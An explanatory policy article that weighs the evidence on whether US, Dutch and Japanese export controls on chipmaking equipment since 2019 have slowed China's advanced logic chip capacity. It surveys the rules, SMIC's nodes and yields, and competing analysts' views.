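# Have export controls on chipmaking equipment slowed China's advanced logic capacity? The evidence since 2020

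## Process nodes, chipmaking equipment and the export rules

Export controls on chipmaking equipment are government rules that require a company to get a licence before it sells certain machines, parts or services abroad. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build nearly all of the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2019 the three governments have restricted sales of these machines to China in steps. The restrictions mainly target China's capacity to make advanced logic chips, the processors that run phones, data centres and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Analysts disagree about how far the restrictions have slowed the growth of that capacity, partly because they define "advanced" differently and a wafer count can refer to either of two wafer sizes.

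### Chips, nodes and yield

Logic chips process data, and memory chips store it. The two main kinds of memory are DRAM, which holds what a computer is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Export rules cover both. China's two leading memory makers, CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND, buy a lot of equipment, but their memory factories add nothing to China's logic capacity.

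Manufacturers sort logic chips by process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres (nm). *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) compares the names to 4G and 5G in mobile telephony, since the number once tracked the size of a transistor but no longer matches any dimension on the chip. At the 3nm node, for example, a transistor's fin is about 5nm wide. A smaller node still packs more transistors into each square millimetre, which generally gives a faster or more economical chip. Nodes also give a rough measure of how far one manufacturer trails another. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, brought its 7nm-class process, N+2, into volume production in 2023. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reached an equivalent in 2018, Samsung in 2019 and Intel in 2021.

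In the older flat transistor, an electrode called the gate sits on top of the channel that carries the current. As channels shrank, the gate could no longer shut the current off cleanly, so from 16/14nm downwards manufacturers stand the channel up as a thin fin and wrap the gate round three sides of it. This design is called a FinFET (fin field-effect transistor), and SMIC reports its advanced production under that name. US rules set the threshold for advanced logic chips at about the same point, 16/14nm or below, and also count DRAM below 18nm and NAND with 128 or more layers as advanced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Some capacity estimates count only 7nm and below, so two figures for "advanced" capacity can differ widely without either being wrong. Chips at 28nm or older are called mature, or legacy, chips.

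Factories, or fabs, build chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and the standard measure of a fab's capacity is the number of wafers it can process in a month. Modern fabs use 12-inch (300mm) wafers, but many older ones use 8-inch wafers, so companies that run both, such as SMIC, often report their total capacity in 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so a fab that can process 40,000 12-inch wafers a month counts as 90,000 in that total.

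The number of working chips a factory makes depends on its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Suppose an AI chip measures 600 square millimetres. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to about 117 such chips, but only about 90 whole chips fit because the wafer is round. At a yield of 40%, 36 of them work, so a factory running 10,000 wafers a month would make 360,000 working chips a month. Raising the yield to 80% would double that output, as would building a second identical factory.

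Yield also depends on chip size, because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws land at random, a flaw density that ruins 60% of these AI chips would ruin only about 14% of phone processors of 100 square millimetres, so a good yield on a phone chip is weak evidence of a good yield on an AI chip.

### The machines, their makers and their buyers

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The steps run in loops, building the chip one layer at a time. A deposition machine lays a thin film on the wafer. A coater covers the film with a light-sensitive chemical, a lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto it, and an etcher uses ionised gas to remove the film wherever the pattern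 has left it bare. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Between these steps, cleaning machines remove stray particles, and metrology and inspection machines measure the result and look for defects.

The scanner limits how fine the pattern can be, and regulators have given it the most attention. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193nm. Immersion DUV scanners sharpen the image by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5nm light, which a laser produces by striking droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, as Chris McGuire explained in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee. (McGuire helped develop US export control policy in government and now argues for tightening it.) Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners.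 A factory without them can still make 7nm-class chips on immersion DUV scanners by multiple patterning, building one fine layer from several exposures or etch steps.

Equipment makes up 70 to 80% of the cost of a new advanced fab, according to both IAPS and McGuire. IAPS puts the cost of a whole plant at $10 billion to $20 billion, which implies between $7 billion and $16 billion for machines. The total is high partly because a single machine can cost $5–10 million, and an EUV scanner nearly $400 million. The number of machines needed explains much of the rest. A wafer passes through the same types of machine dozens of times, and each machine can process only so many wafers an hour, so doubling a plant's output takes roughly twice as many machines. A ban on machines can therefore limit the number of advanced chips a country makes as well as their quality, and subsidies help only if a supplier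 is able to sell the machines.

Five companies hold 80 to 85% of the world chipmaking equipment market, by McGuire's figures. ASML dominates lithography. Of the three American firms, Applied Materials mainly sells deposition, etch and implant machines, Lam Research specialises in etch and deposition, and KLA specialises in inspection and metrology. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes coaters, etchers and deposition machines. The advanced machines of ASML and Tokyo Electron contain components that only American firms make, which gives Washington leverage over foreign equipment.

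Among the companies that buy chipmaking equipment, Shanghai-based SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). Hua Hong, also based in Shanghai, is the second largest and makes mostly mature chips, though McGuire reports that its unit Huali is developing a 7nm FinFET process. Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group, designs phone processors and AI chips, many of which SMIC makes. It also has ties to a network of newer fabs.

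### Three sets of rules that are easy to confuse

Equipment controls limit which machines a Chinese factory can buy and who may repair them. AI-chip controls limit the sale of finished processors, chiefly Nvidia's, to Chinese customers. People confuse the two partly because the US rules of 7 October 2022 included both, but they have since changed separately. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department approved Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China in August 2025, months after requiring a licence for it. Such decisions don't change the equipment rules.

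The 2020 foundry rule targeted Huawei. It used the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department extended that authority to chips made for Huawei anywhere in the world with American equipment or software, and TSMC, which had made Huawei's best processors, stopped supplying it that September. On paper the rule also applied to SMIC, which uses American machines, but it did not take any of those machines away.

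The foundry rule and the AI-chip controls gave Chinese designers a reason to look for a manufacturer at home. Grunewald and Phenicie argue that the 2022 restrictions encourage domestic production by cutting Chinese firms off from foreign suppliers. A rise in SMIC's advanced output could therefore be partly due to these rules, even while the equipment controls were holding it back.

### The equipment rules from 2019 to 2024

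Export controls on equipment can target an item, a buyer or an end use, and the current rules combine all three. An item control covers only listed machines, wherever in China they are going. A buyer control works through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organisations to which exports need a licence, and does not cover unlisted affiliates. An end-use control covers anything a factory would use to make advanced chips, but enforcing it depends on what the seller knows about the customer.

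The first big step against Chinese logic chipmaking came in 2019, when the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to any buyer in China. The block did not cover DUV scanners or the etch, deposition and inspection machines that a factory also needs.

On 18 December 2020 Commerce put SMIC itself on the Entity List. It adopted a presumption of refusing licences for items uniquely required to make chips at 10nm and below, and said it would judge other applications case by case. The word "uniquely" greatly narrowed the presumption, because most machines on a 7nm line can also process 14nm or 28nm wafers. SMIC was already unable to get the EUV scanner, the clearest example of a machine used only for the finer nodes. The listing therefore left room for a large trade under licence, and it did not cover foreign machines with little American content. McGuire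 adds that several listed SMIC subsidiaries, including those in Tianjin and Suzhou, still face a more permissive licensing policy than the parent company.

The stated aim changed in September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He tied that aim to no specific node, quantity or date. McGuire describes the administration's goal more strictly, as denying and degrading China's ability to make any advanced chips. A Chinese 7nm chip counts as a failure under McGuire's version, but the controls could still be succeeding under Sullivan's if the leading foreign chipmakers have pulled further ahead.

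The rules of 7 October 2022 followed within weeks and extended the controls from named companies to the whole country. American suppliers needed a licence to send certain advanced machines anywhere in China, or to send any item under US jurisdiction to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. The rules also restricted parts for Chinese toolmakers. US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents and companies, could no longer support advanced production in China without a licence, even when the machine was foreign. McGuire writes that American companies responded to the limits on servicing by halting all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese factories.

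The 2022 controls left Dutch and Japanese companies free to sell whatever their own governments allowed. They also gave factories a reason to stay just outside the definitions that triggered the restrictions. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that CXMT recalculated the features of its memory chips so that they fell below the thresholds.

Japan announced its own controls in May 2023, and they took effect in July. The Netherlands announced its controls in June, and they took effect in September. The Japanese rules covered 23 types of equipment, and the Dutch rules covered ASML's more capable immersion DUV scanners and some deposition machines. According to McGuire's comparison, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have aligned their lists of machines restricted for all of China, but the lists all omit some DUV scanners that China needs for advanced chips and that only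 Dutch and Japanese firms make. The countries differ more in how they treat advanced factories. The United States blocks all its machines from going to them, while the allies block only certain advanced ones. The allies also place few limits on components for Chinese toolmakers and largely permit servicing, so engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron can work in factories that American engineers have had to leave.

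On 17 October 2023 the United States narrowed the gap in lithography controls by claiming authority over sales of two older ASML immersion models to Chinese factories making advanced chips, if the machines contained any American content. Factories that made mature chips, or convinced the seller that they did, could still buy them. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024.

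In the last major US update, on 2 December 2024, Commerce added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List, including most of China's toolmakers, and controlled more of the "node-agnostic" machines used in both mature and advanced production. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to equipment. According to McGuire, it did so because overseas subsidiaries of American and allied firms had been selling to listed Chinese fabs from third countries, which the earlier rules allowed. Under the new rule, a listed machine from a plant in Malaysia or Singapore needed a US licence if it contained even one chip made with American technology, and so did any machine bound for 16 named Chinese factories. But Commerce exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so the Dutch and Japanese governments still largely decided what ASML and Tokyo Electron could ship from home.

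### Rules and bills since 2025

The second Trump administration has mostly applied the existing controls to more entities. Commerce listed 42 more Chinese entities in March 2025 and 23 in September, some of them for allegedly supplying controlled equipment to SMIC. From the end of 2025, it also withdrew the standing permission that had let Samsung and SK Hynix equip their Chinese plants without individual licences, though those plants make memory chips, not logic. The Dutch government began requiring licences for more measurement and inspection machines in April 2025.

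In September 2025 Commerce extended the Entity List automatically to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule would have removed much of the advantage of using an unlisted subsidiary, but Commerce suspended it after about six weeks as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to last until November 2026. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, judged that the US controls had not been substantively updated since December 2024.

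Congress has taken up the gap between US and allied controls. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, and senators introduced a companion bill. As first written, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gives the government 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. Allied supplier countries then have 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. If they do not, the United States must impose the controls on their companies, including a policy of refusing all licences to service machines in the covered factories. The sponsors' summary, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, names immersion DUV scanners as an example of the equipment the Act would bar from all of China. The Act also places every facility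 of SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC under the controls, which would deal with the problem of unlisted affiliates for those five groups. ChinaTalk describes the Act as close to permanent because no president could undo it alone, although the text as introduced expires after five years.

Lawmakers later softened the bill by easing its limits on cryogenic etching, which is done at very low temperatures. Existing US rules already restrict these etching machines when they are bound for advanced fabs, so Tom's Hardware calls the concession narrower than it looks. The revised bill kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion DUV machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*.

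In December 2026 a version of the Act was in the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress passes almost every year and that often carries unrelated measures. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. McGuire told Reuters that the version in the bill was weaker than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that China can currently buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). That description fits immersion DUV machines, though it doesn't name them. The bill's other two export control measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, deal with AI chips.

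Until the text appeared, it was unclear whether the defence bill would include the Act. The Dutch technology news site IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's warning that the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until the following year. The Dutch trade minister, whose government holds that it alone should decide what Dutch companies export, was travelling to Washington to argue against it. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass the package within days. As of 9 December, the House had not voted on the negotiated text and the MATCH Act was not law. Dutch and Japanese companies could still service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, and ASML could still sell some immersion DUV models to China.

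## Three answers to the question

Analysts disagree about how much the equipment controls slowed the growth of China's advanced logic capacity and how long the effect will last, but few now argue that there was no effect. Some see the controls as the main reason China makes so few advanced chips. Others think the controls could have had that effect, but governments let so many machines through that the slowdown was much smaller than intended. A third group thinks any slowdown was limited or temporary, and that the controls pushed China to build an equipment industry that will eventually make the controls irrelevant.

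### The controls as the main brake

McGuire makes the fullest version of this case in testimony from November 2025, starting with China's dependence on foreign machines. A fab that used only Chinese equipment could probably make no chips finer than 90nm, a generation that first reached the market in 2004. The United States and its allies withheld the best foreign machines, above all the EUV scanner. China's progress then stalled at about the point where those machines begin to matter, and it still could not make logic chips better than 7nm at scale. McGuire doubts that China could make many 5nm chips without EUV scanners and advanced American etch and deposition machines, because yields would be very low.

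McGuire concludes that the controls are the "single biggest constraint" on Chinese chipmaking, but the testimony doesn't measure other possible constraints, such as a shortage of experienced engineers or badly run state investment. The evidence is also stronger on how advanced a chip China can make than on how many it can make. McGuire expects China to produce growing numbers of 7nm chips unless governments tighten the rules.

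In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller considers what would have happened if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale of SMIC's first EUV scanner, which was due in 2019. Miller reasons that SMIC would have bought many more, that Beijing would have increased its investment to match, and that SMIC would probably have become the largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. He adds that Western firms would have expected lower profits and built less, as they have in mature chips. Apart from the blocked sale, these steps are judgements rather than facts. Samsung and Intel could buy all the EUV scanners they wanted and still fell behind TSMC, so the scanners alone would not have guaranteed SMIC second place.

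Miller and IAPS both point to how few AI chips China makes. IAPS expects China to produce 1–2% as many in 2026 as US companies do. Miller cites the US commerce secretary's estimate that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In 2024, China legally imported about a million Nvidia chips. Until that year, a shell company working with Huawei also illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Huawei would have had little reason to take that risk if SMIC could have supplied the same chips in the same numbers.

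However, these figures are a poor guide to logic capacity. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM mounted beside the processor, so a factory can make processors that go unused for lack of memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the HBM shortage is its main limit in the near term. SMIC also uses much of its advanced capacity for phone processors, which an AI chip count leaves out. Equipment controls on memory makers may well explain part of the HBM shortage, but that would be an effect on memory production, not on logic capacity.

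Sources also use the 1–2% range to mean different things. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) gives it as China's share of the capacity of the whole "US-led chip ecosystem", which would cover much more than AI chips.

Huawei's product plans are further evidence, though indirect. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire is a fellow, reports that Huawei's roadmap showed its next AI chip for 2026 as less powerful than its best existing one. The article suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make high-performing chips at scale, and attributes SMIC's position at 7nm to the equipment controls. The roadmap is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, because a company might also choose a simpler chip that is cheaper to make or needs less memory, which is scarce.

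### What "generations behind" measures

McGuire's most quotable evidence is a count of generations, which puts China's leading process two behind those of Intel, Samsung and TSMC in 2019 and three behind in 2025. McGuire seems to list the nodes in order and count the steps between them. In August 2019 SMIC was starting production at 14nm while the leaders were at 7nm, a gap of two steps if 10nm counts as a generation. By late 2025 SMIC was at 7nm and the leaders were moving to 2nm, a gap of three steps (5nm, 3nm and 2nm).

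The measure ignores quantity. A company that processes 1,000 wafers a month at 7nm ranks the same as one that processes 100,000. If SMIC doubled its 7nm capacity in the year that TSMC introduced a new node, the gap would widen by a generation even though China could make twice as many advanced wafers. The gap can also grow because the leaders sped up, even if China has not slowed down.

McGuire also uses different standards for the two dates. The 2019 figure rests on a report that SMIC was beginning 14nm production, while the 2025 figure is based on what SMIC can make at scale. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study how they were made, has since confirmed that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, and has compared that process with the industry's 5nm. By the 2019 standard, N+3 would count, and SMIC might be less than three full generations behind. By the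 2025 standard, SMIC's 14nm process might not have counted in 2019, so the starting gap would be larger. Either correction would reduce the widening that McGuire reports.

A 2023 policy brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) proposes a stricter test, under which a country is a "fast follower" only if it makes chips efficiently and at scale some generations behind the frontier. The brief found no evidence that China had efficient, large-scale lines at 14nm or 7nm that used no American equipment. A single phone chip on sale would not meet this test, because it shows only that the process works.

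Measured in years, SMIC's lag hardly changed between 2019 and 2023, a period that included the 2020 listing. Intel was selling 14nm chips in 2014 and TSMC began 16nm production in 2015, so SMIC was four or five years late when it reached 14nm in 2019. Its 7nm-class process reached volume production in 2023, five years after TSMC's. The gap has widened since, because TSMC began making 5nm chips in 2020 and SMIC had no equivalent at scale when McGuire testified in 2025.

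Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, warned in November 2024 that estimates like the claim, based on some teardowns of SMIC's chips, that the company is only three years behind TSMC can mislead (*The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, American Affairs).

McGuire's testimony contains a number that has had less attention but is more useful, because it takes quantity into account. It puts the most advanced node at which China has enough capacity five generations behind the leaders, which is 14nm on the same count. But McGuire doesn't explain how to tell when a country has enough capacity at a node, and gives no matching figure for 2019, so the number can't show whether China has lost ground.

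### A brake that Washington applied loosely

In *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023), Douglas Fuller, a political economist at Copenhagen Business School, examined how Washington applied the 2022 controls. Much like McGuire, he started from the premise that Chinese toolmakers could not replace the critical foreign machines, so refusing licences would have hurt. The Commerce Department could have refused licences but approved them widely, so SMIC got the machines it needed. Fuller called the 7nm-class processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone a "direct result" of loose licensing.

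Fuller's evidence about the licences themselves is thin, since it comes from an interview with one source close to the American equipment makers, but sales figures support it. Applied Materials and Lam Research sold less to China for nearly three quarters after October 2022, then saw large-scale buying in the third quarter of 2023. He also reports that SMIC ordered machines in the name of its older fabs when only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly have used them.

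Commerce put the memory maker YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022 and was much stricter with it than with SMIC or CXMT, according to Fuller. The effect showed in Lam's sales. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) quotes Lam's finance chief telling investors that a Chinese NAND customer, perhaps Lam's largest, was strong in 2022 and "went away" in 2023. Strict licensing could evidently stop American sales to a chosen company. It is less clear whether it also stopped YMTC, because the company went on making memory with other machines.

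Some of the rules were weak as written, whoever administered them. The finest detail a scanner can print is given by a standard formula:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes the lens, and k₁ is a factor for how much blur the process can tolerate. Fuller explains that the original 2022 rule covered scanners with a resolution of 45nm or finer, but required the resolution to be calculated with k₁ set at 0.35. An immersion DUV scanner has a wavelength of 193nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives 50nm and the rule did not cover it, although in practice it can print details of 38nm. The Dutch controls and the October 2023 US revision fixed much of this by using a different measure, how accurately a scanner lines up one layer over another.

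Fuller was also worried by other parts of that revision. For some equipment, the revision replaced "capable of" advanced production with "designed for" it, so a seller could argue that a machine designed for an older node fell outside the rule even if it also worked at a more advanced one. Fuller outlined three possible futures. Under strict licensing, SMIC's machines would gradually wear out and its most advanced node would slip back from 7nm to 14nm. Under moderate licensing, SMIC could keep its 7nm lines and perhaps add some. Under loose licensing, it could add many more. Fuller thought the loose case much less likely than the other two because Congress would object. The strict case, at least, has not happened. SMIC still makes 7nm-class chips, and in 2024 China bought far more immersion DUV scanners than in earlier years. Fuller does not appear to have revised his verdict in print.

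The research firm SemiAnalysis made a harsher judgement at about the same time, which it has since changed. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) declared in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that US sanctions had failed. They argued that SMIC could buy most of its etch, deposition and inspection machines for 28nm production and then use them at 7nm. The immersion DUV scanners still on sale included the model that TSMC had used to bring its 7nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month. They thought the controls were limiting neither the quality nor the quantity of China's chips, and expected a true 5nm chip from SMIC in 2025 or 2026.

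Patel and colleagues still belonged in this camp, because they thought stronger controls would work. They listed 20 measures, including bans on immersion scanners, servicing, photomasks and etching gases, and concluded that together these could stop the Chinese industry "in its tracks".

A year later the firm's tone had changed. The 2024 report by Patel and colleagues described the existing controls as effective but in need of updates and better enforcement. It put China about five years behind in advanced logic and reported rumours of poor yields. It also described how the controls were eroding, citing two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One building was on the Entity List, while the other could import machines for mature chips.

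In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the controls had been "effective in constraining and limiting Chinese chip production capabilities". Most of their argument was about memory. They forecast that Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips would fall from 805,000 in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 for lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They thought output could exceed 5 million if there were enough memory for every processor, and they expected that SMIC's logic capacity would soon stop being the limit. SemiAnalysis had therefore come to believe that the controls were holding back China's AI chips, but it still doubted that they kept SMIC from adding wafer capacity.

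Its view of SMIC's yield changed more clearly, from good in 2023 to poor in 2025, and it listed export controls among the causes of the poor yield. Some of that change may come from looking at a different chip. In 2023 Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC's process had about 0.14 flaws per square centimetre. At that density about 87% of 100-square-millimetre phone processors would work, but only about 43% of 600-square-millimetre AI chips.

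The most recent case that the controls were too loose comes from Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, in their April 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute. They think the EUV ban worked but that the 2022 rules left a "critical gap" by allowing sales of immersion DUV scanners. Chinese chipmakers have used those scanners to expand much faster than American policymakers expected. They cite estimates that with this workaround, SMIC's 5nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%, but a government that wants the chips badly enough can pay that. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, July 2026) adds that Huawei was close to producing advanced AI chips by the millions.

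McGuire lists many of the same loopholes as Fuller and SemiAnalysis and wants many of the same remedies, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. All of them think that withholding machines holds China back. They describe the effect so differently partly because they compare China's capacity with different baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China can process 50,000 advanced wafers a month, but would have reached 120,000 without controls and only 10,000 under strict ones. McGuire and Miller compare the 50,000 with 120,000 and conclude that the controls have slowed China a lot, while Fuller compares it with 10,000 and concludes that they have slowed it only a little.

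Even so, analysts disagree about whether SMIC could buy as many machines for 7nm production as it wanted. If it could, the controls kept it from finer nodes but barely reduced the number of 7nm wafers it could process. If it couldn't, they reduced that number too. SemiAnalysis took the view in 2023 that it could. McGuire implies that it couldn't by saying that China is short of capacity at every node finer than 14nm, though low yields at SMIC or slow construction could also cause a shortage.

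### A limited or passing effect

People who expect the slowdown to pass argue that the controls have pushed Chinese chipmakers to buy domestic equipment. For decades Beijing urged Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and from 2014 it also put large sums into domestic equipment. The customers mostly resisted, because foreign products were better and a fab that installs an inferior machine loses wafers. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that manufacturers now have a reason to try domestic suppliers because they might lose their foreign ones. Their orders give Chinese toolmakers revenue and working factories in which to improve their machines, neither of which years of subsidy had reliably provided. The paper concludes that the controls' "principal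 effect" was to speed up the use of Chinese equipment and products, and that any advantage for the United States may be short-lived.

The CSIS paper accepts that the equipment controls have, for now, limited China's ability to go beyond 7nm. It also notes that China's total output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022 following the controls. That fall is weak evidence of their effect, because the 2022 controls came in October, after more than nine months of the year's production, and the rules did not target most of the chips in the total.

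Triolo goes further, writing in *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026) that the American strategy of exploiting choke points has failed. He argues that without the controls, Chinese fabs competing at advanced nodes would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic machines, and that the October 2022 rules added "rocket fuel" to the toolmakers' efforts. He expects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to run with half its machines made in China, which he thinks nobody would have considered possible in 2022.

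Much of the detail in Triolo's essays suggests that the controls have slowed China so far. In 2024 he wrote that they limited SMIC's ability to make advanced chips, and that most industry observers saw 5nm as the limit for its existing DUV scanners. In 2026 he described SMIC pushing those scanners beyond their intended use, with low and inconsistent yields, and expected Huawei's own fabs to struggle to reach commercial yields even at 14nm. He thinks full independence from American technology is "still quite distant". When he calls the strategy a failure, he means that it did not stop China from developing alternatives, not that China has as much advanced capacity today as it would have had with free access to machines.

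Some Chinese executives question whether the process node is the right thing to measure. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, argued in an interview reported in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) that customers need a certain level of computing performance and have little reason to care what the process is called. He says that multiple patterning, stacked chips and better system design now let China's logic chips perform at the level of 7nm and 5nm ones. SMIC's founder, Zhang Rujing, has also warned against fixating on 2nm, according to DIGITIMES's *China's semiconductor godfather warns against 2nm fixation*.

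Xie's argument is a fair criticism of the generations count, but it makes the number of wafers more important. A designer who cannot get a finer chip can link several coarser ones, which takes more silicon for the same computing power. Xie also acknowledges that multiple patterning takes longer and costs much more, which makes it better suited to specialised batches than to high-volume consumer chips. Because Xie co-founded SMIC, this admission is more informative than his confidence in Chinese engineers.

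Huawei's leaders say that the controls forced them to invest. Its chairman has thanked the United States for encouraging Chinese firms to do their own research, according to *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry* in Tom's Hardware. Huawei is under sanctions, so it has an obvious interest in persuading Washington that they backfire. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, sounded less grateful in a late 2024 remark quoted by Triolo. He said that American tools were "very good", but that Huawei could not use them and "had no choice" but to make its own.

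The main objection to this account is that China was trying to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. Another CSIS publication, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, points out that this was official policy before April 2018, when the United States stopped sales of American-designed chips to the telecoms company ZTE. Triolo rejects the idea that China had always aggressively pursued self-reliance in chips. Both can be right, since a ministry can set a target for domestic machines that factory managers ignore, so the important question is when the managers began to buy them. Chinese firms' share of deposition machine purchases by domestic foundries rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, according to figures in Fuller's article. Nearly all of that increase came before the 2022 controls, although it followed the earlier measures against Huawei and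 overlapped with the 2020 listing.

Even if the controls helped Chinese toolmakers, they would have raised China's advanced logic capacity only if domestic machines added more than the missing foreign ones took away. A production line needs every type of machine, and the lithography scanner is the one China finds hardest to replace. In early 2026 SMIC appeared to be testing a Chinese immersion DUV scanner that was probably meant for 28nm chips, according to Triolo, and it still used ASML's scanners for 7nm production. The claim that controls have strengthened China's advanced logic industry is therefore mostly a forecast. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* makes the boldest version of it, suggesting that subsidised Chinese research could produce technology that leapfrogs today's best.

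For the localisation camp, YMTC shows that a company can survive strict controls. It has worked without American tools since 2022, and Triolo cites industry reports that its memory replaced South Korean chips in a Huawei phone released in 2024. But Fuller notes that lithography is the main obstacle in producing logic chips and not in producing NAND, so SMIC might not recover in the same way.

### Questions that evidence could answer

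Several of these disagreements come down to facts that someone could, at least in principle, count or date:

- How many wafers a month could China process at 14nm and at 7nm or below in each year since 2020, and how does that compare with what its companies had planned before the controls? A large shortfall would support McGuire and Miller. Growth close to plan would mean that the controls affected the fineness of the chips more than their number.
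- Did SMIC's revenue from FinFET chips slow after the 2020 listing or after October 2022, and did it recover? Fuller's account predicts a mild setback while licences were easy to get.
- Did China's advanced capacity grow more slowly than its mature capacity, where manufacturers had similar subsidies and much freer access to machines?
- How many machines suitable for 7nm production reached Chinese fabs after each new rule? If deliveries hardly fell, the loose-controls view gains and the main-brake view has to rest almost entirely on EUV.
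- How many working chips does SMIC get from a 7nm or N+3 wafer, and at what cost? A low yield could make a large wafer capacity much less valuable than it looks.
- Did Chinese projects run late for reasons that had nothing to do with foreign machines, such as weak demand, mismanagement or a lack of skilled staff? McGuire's ranking of causes depends on the answer.
- When did advanced fabs start using Chinese machines for the most critical steps, and have those machines added capacity that foreign ones would not have supplied anyway?

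## How much advanced logic capacity China has built

SMIC published figures for its advanced capacity in 2020, when that capacity was still small. Most figures for later years come from banks, research firms and unnamed people in the industry. They suggest that at the end of 2025 China could process between just under 20,000 and about 50,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below. Even the higher figure is less than one consultancy had forecast for 2021. However, if the higher figure is right, SMIC has passed the target it set before its 2020 listing.

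### What SMIC planned before the 2020 listing

SMIC built its first advanced lines through SMIC South, a Shanghai joint venture with state-backed investment funds. In *Discloseable and Connected Transaction* (2020), a circular to independent shareholders voting on new funding for the venture, SMIC reported that SMIC South could process 6,000 14nm wafers a month and aimed to reach 35,000 a month at 14nm and below. It gave no date for the target.

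The circular put the plan's total investment at $9.06 billion, including $6.5 billion in capital that the partners had to pay in by the end of 2020. Four state-backed funds were to supply about $4 billion of that capital. SMIC was also preparing to sell shares in Shanghai for more than 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), and Caixin (2020) reported that about 40% of the proceeds would go to expanding SMIC South.

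The partners signed the agreement in May 2020, after the Dutch government had blocked SMIC's EUV scanner but seven months before the United States put SMIC on the Entity List. The target of 35,000 is therefore a reasonable benchmark for measuring the effects of the listing and later controls. It can't show how much the EUV block reduced capacity, because SMIC may already have lowered its plans in response.

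In February 2019, before the block, Handel Jones, chief executive of the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), made a much higher forecast. He predicted that SMIC would have capacity for 70,000 wafers a month at 14nm, 10nm and 7nm by the last quarter of 2021. Shilov (2019), in *SMIC To Start 14nm Mass Production in H1 2019*, quoted the forecast and reported that SMIC expected its EUV scanner within months.

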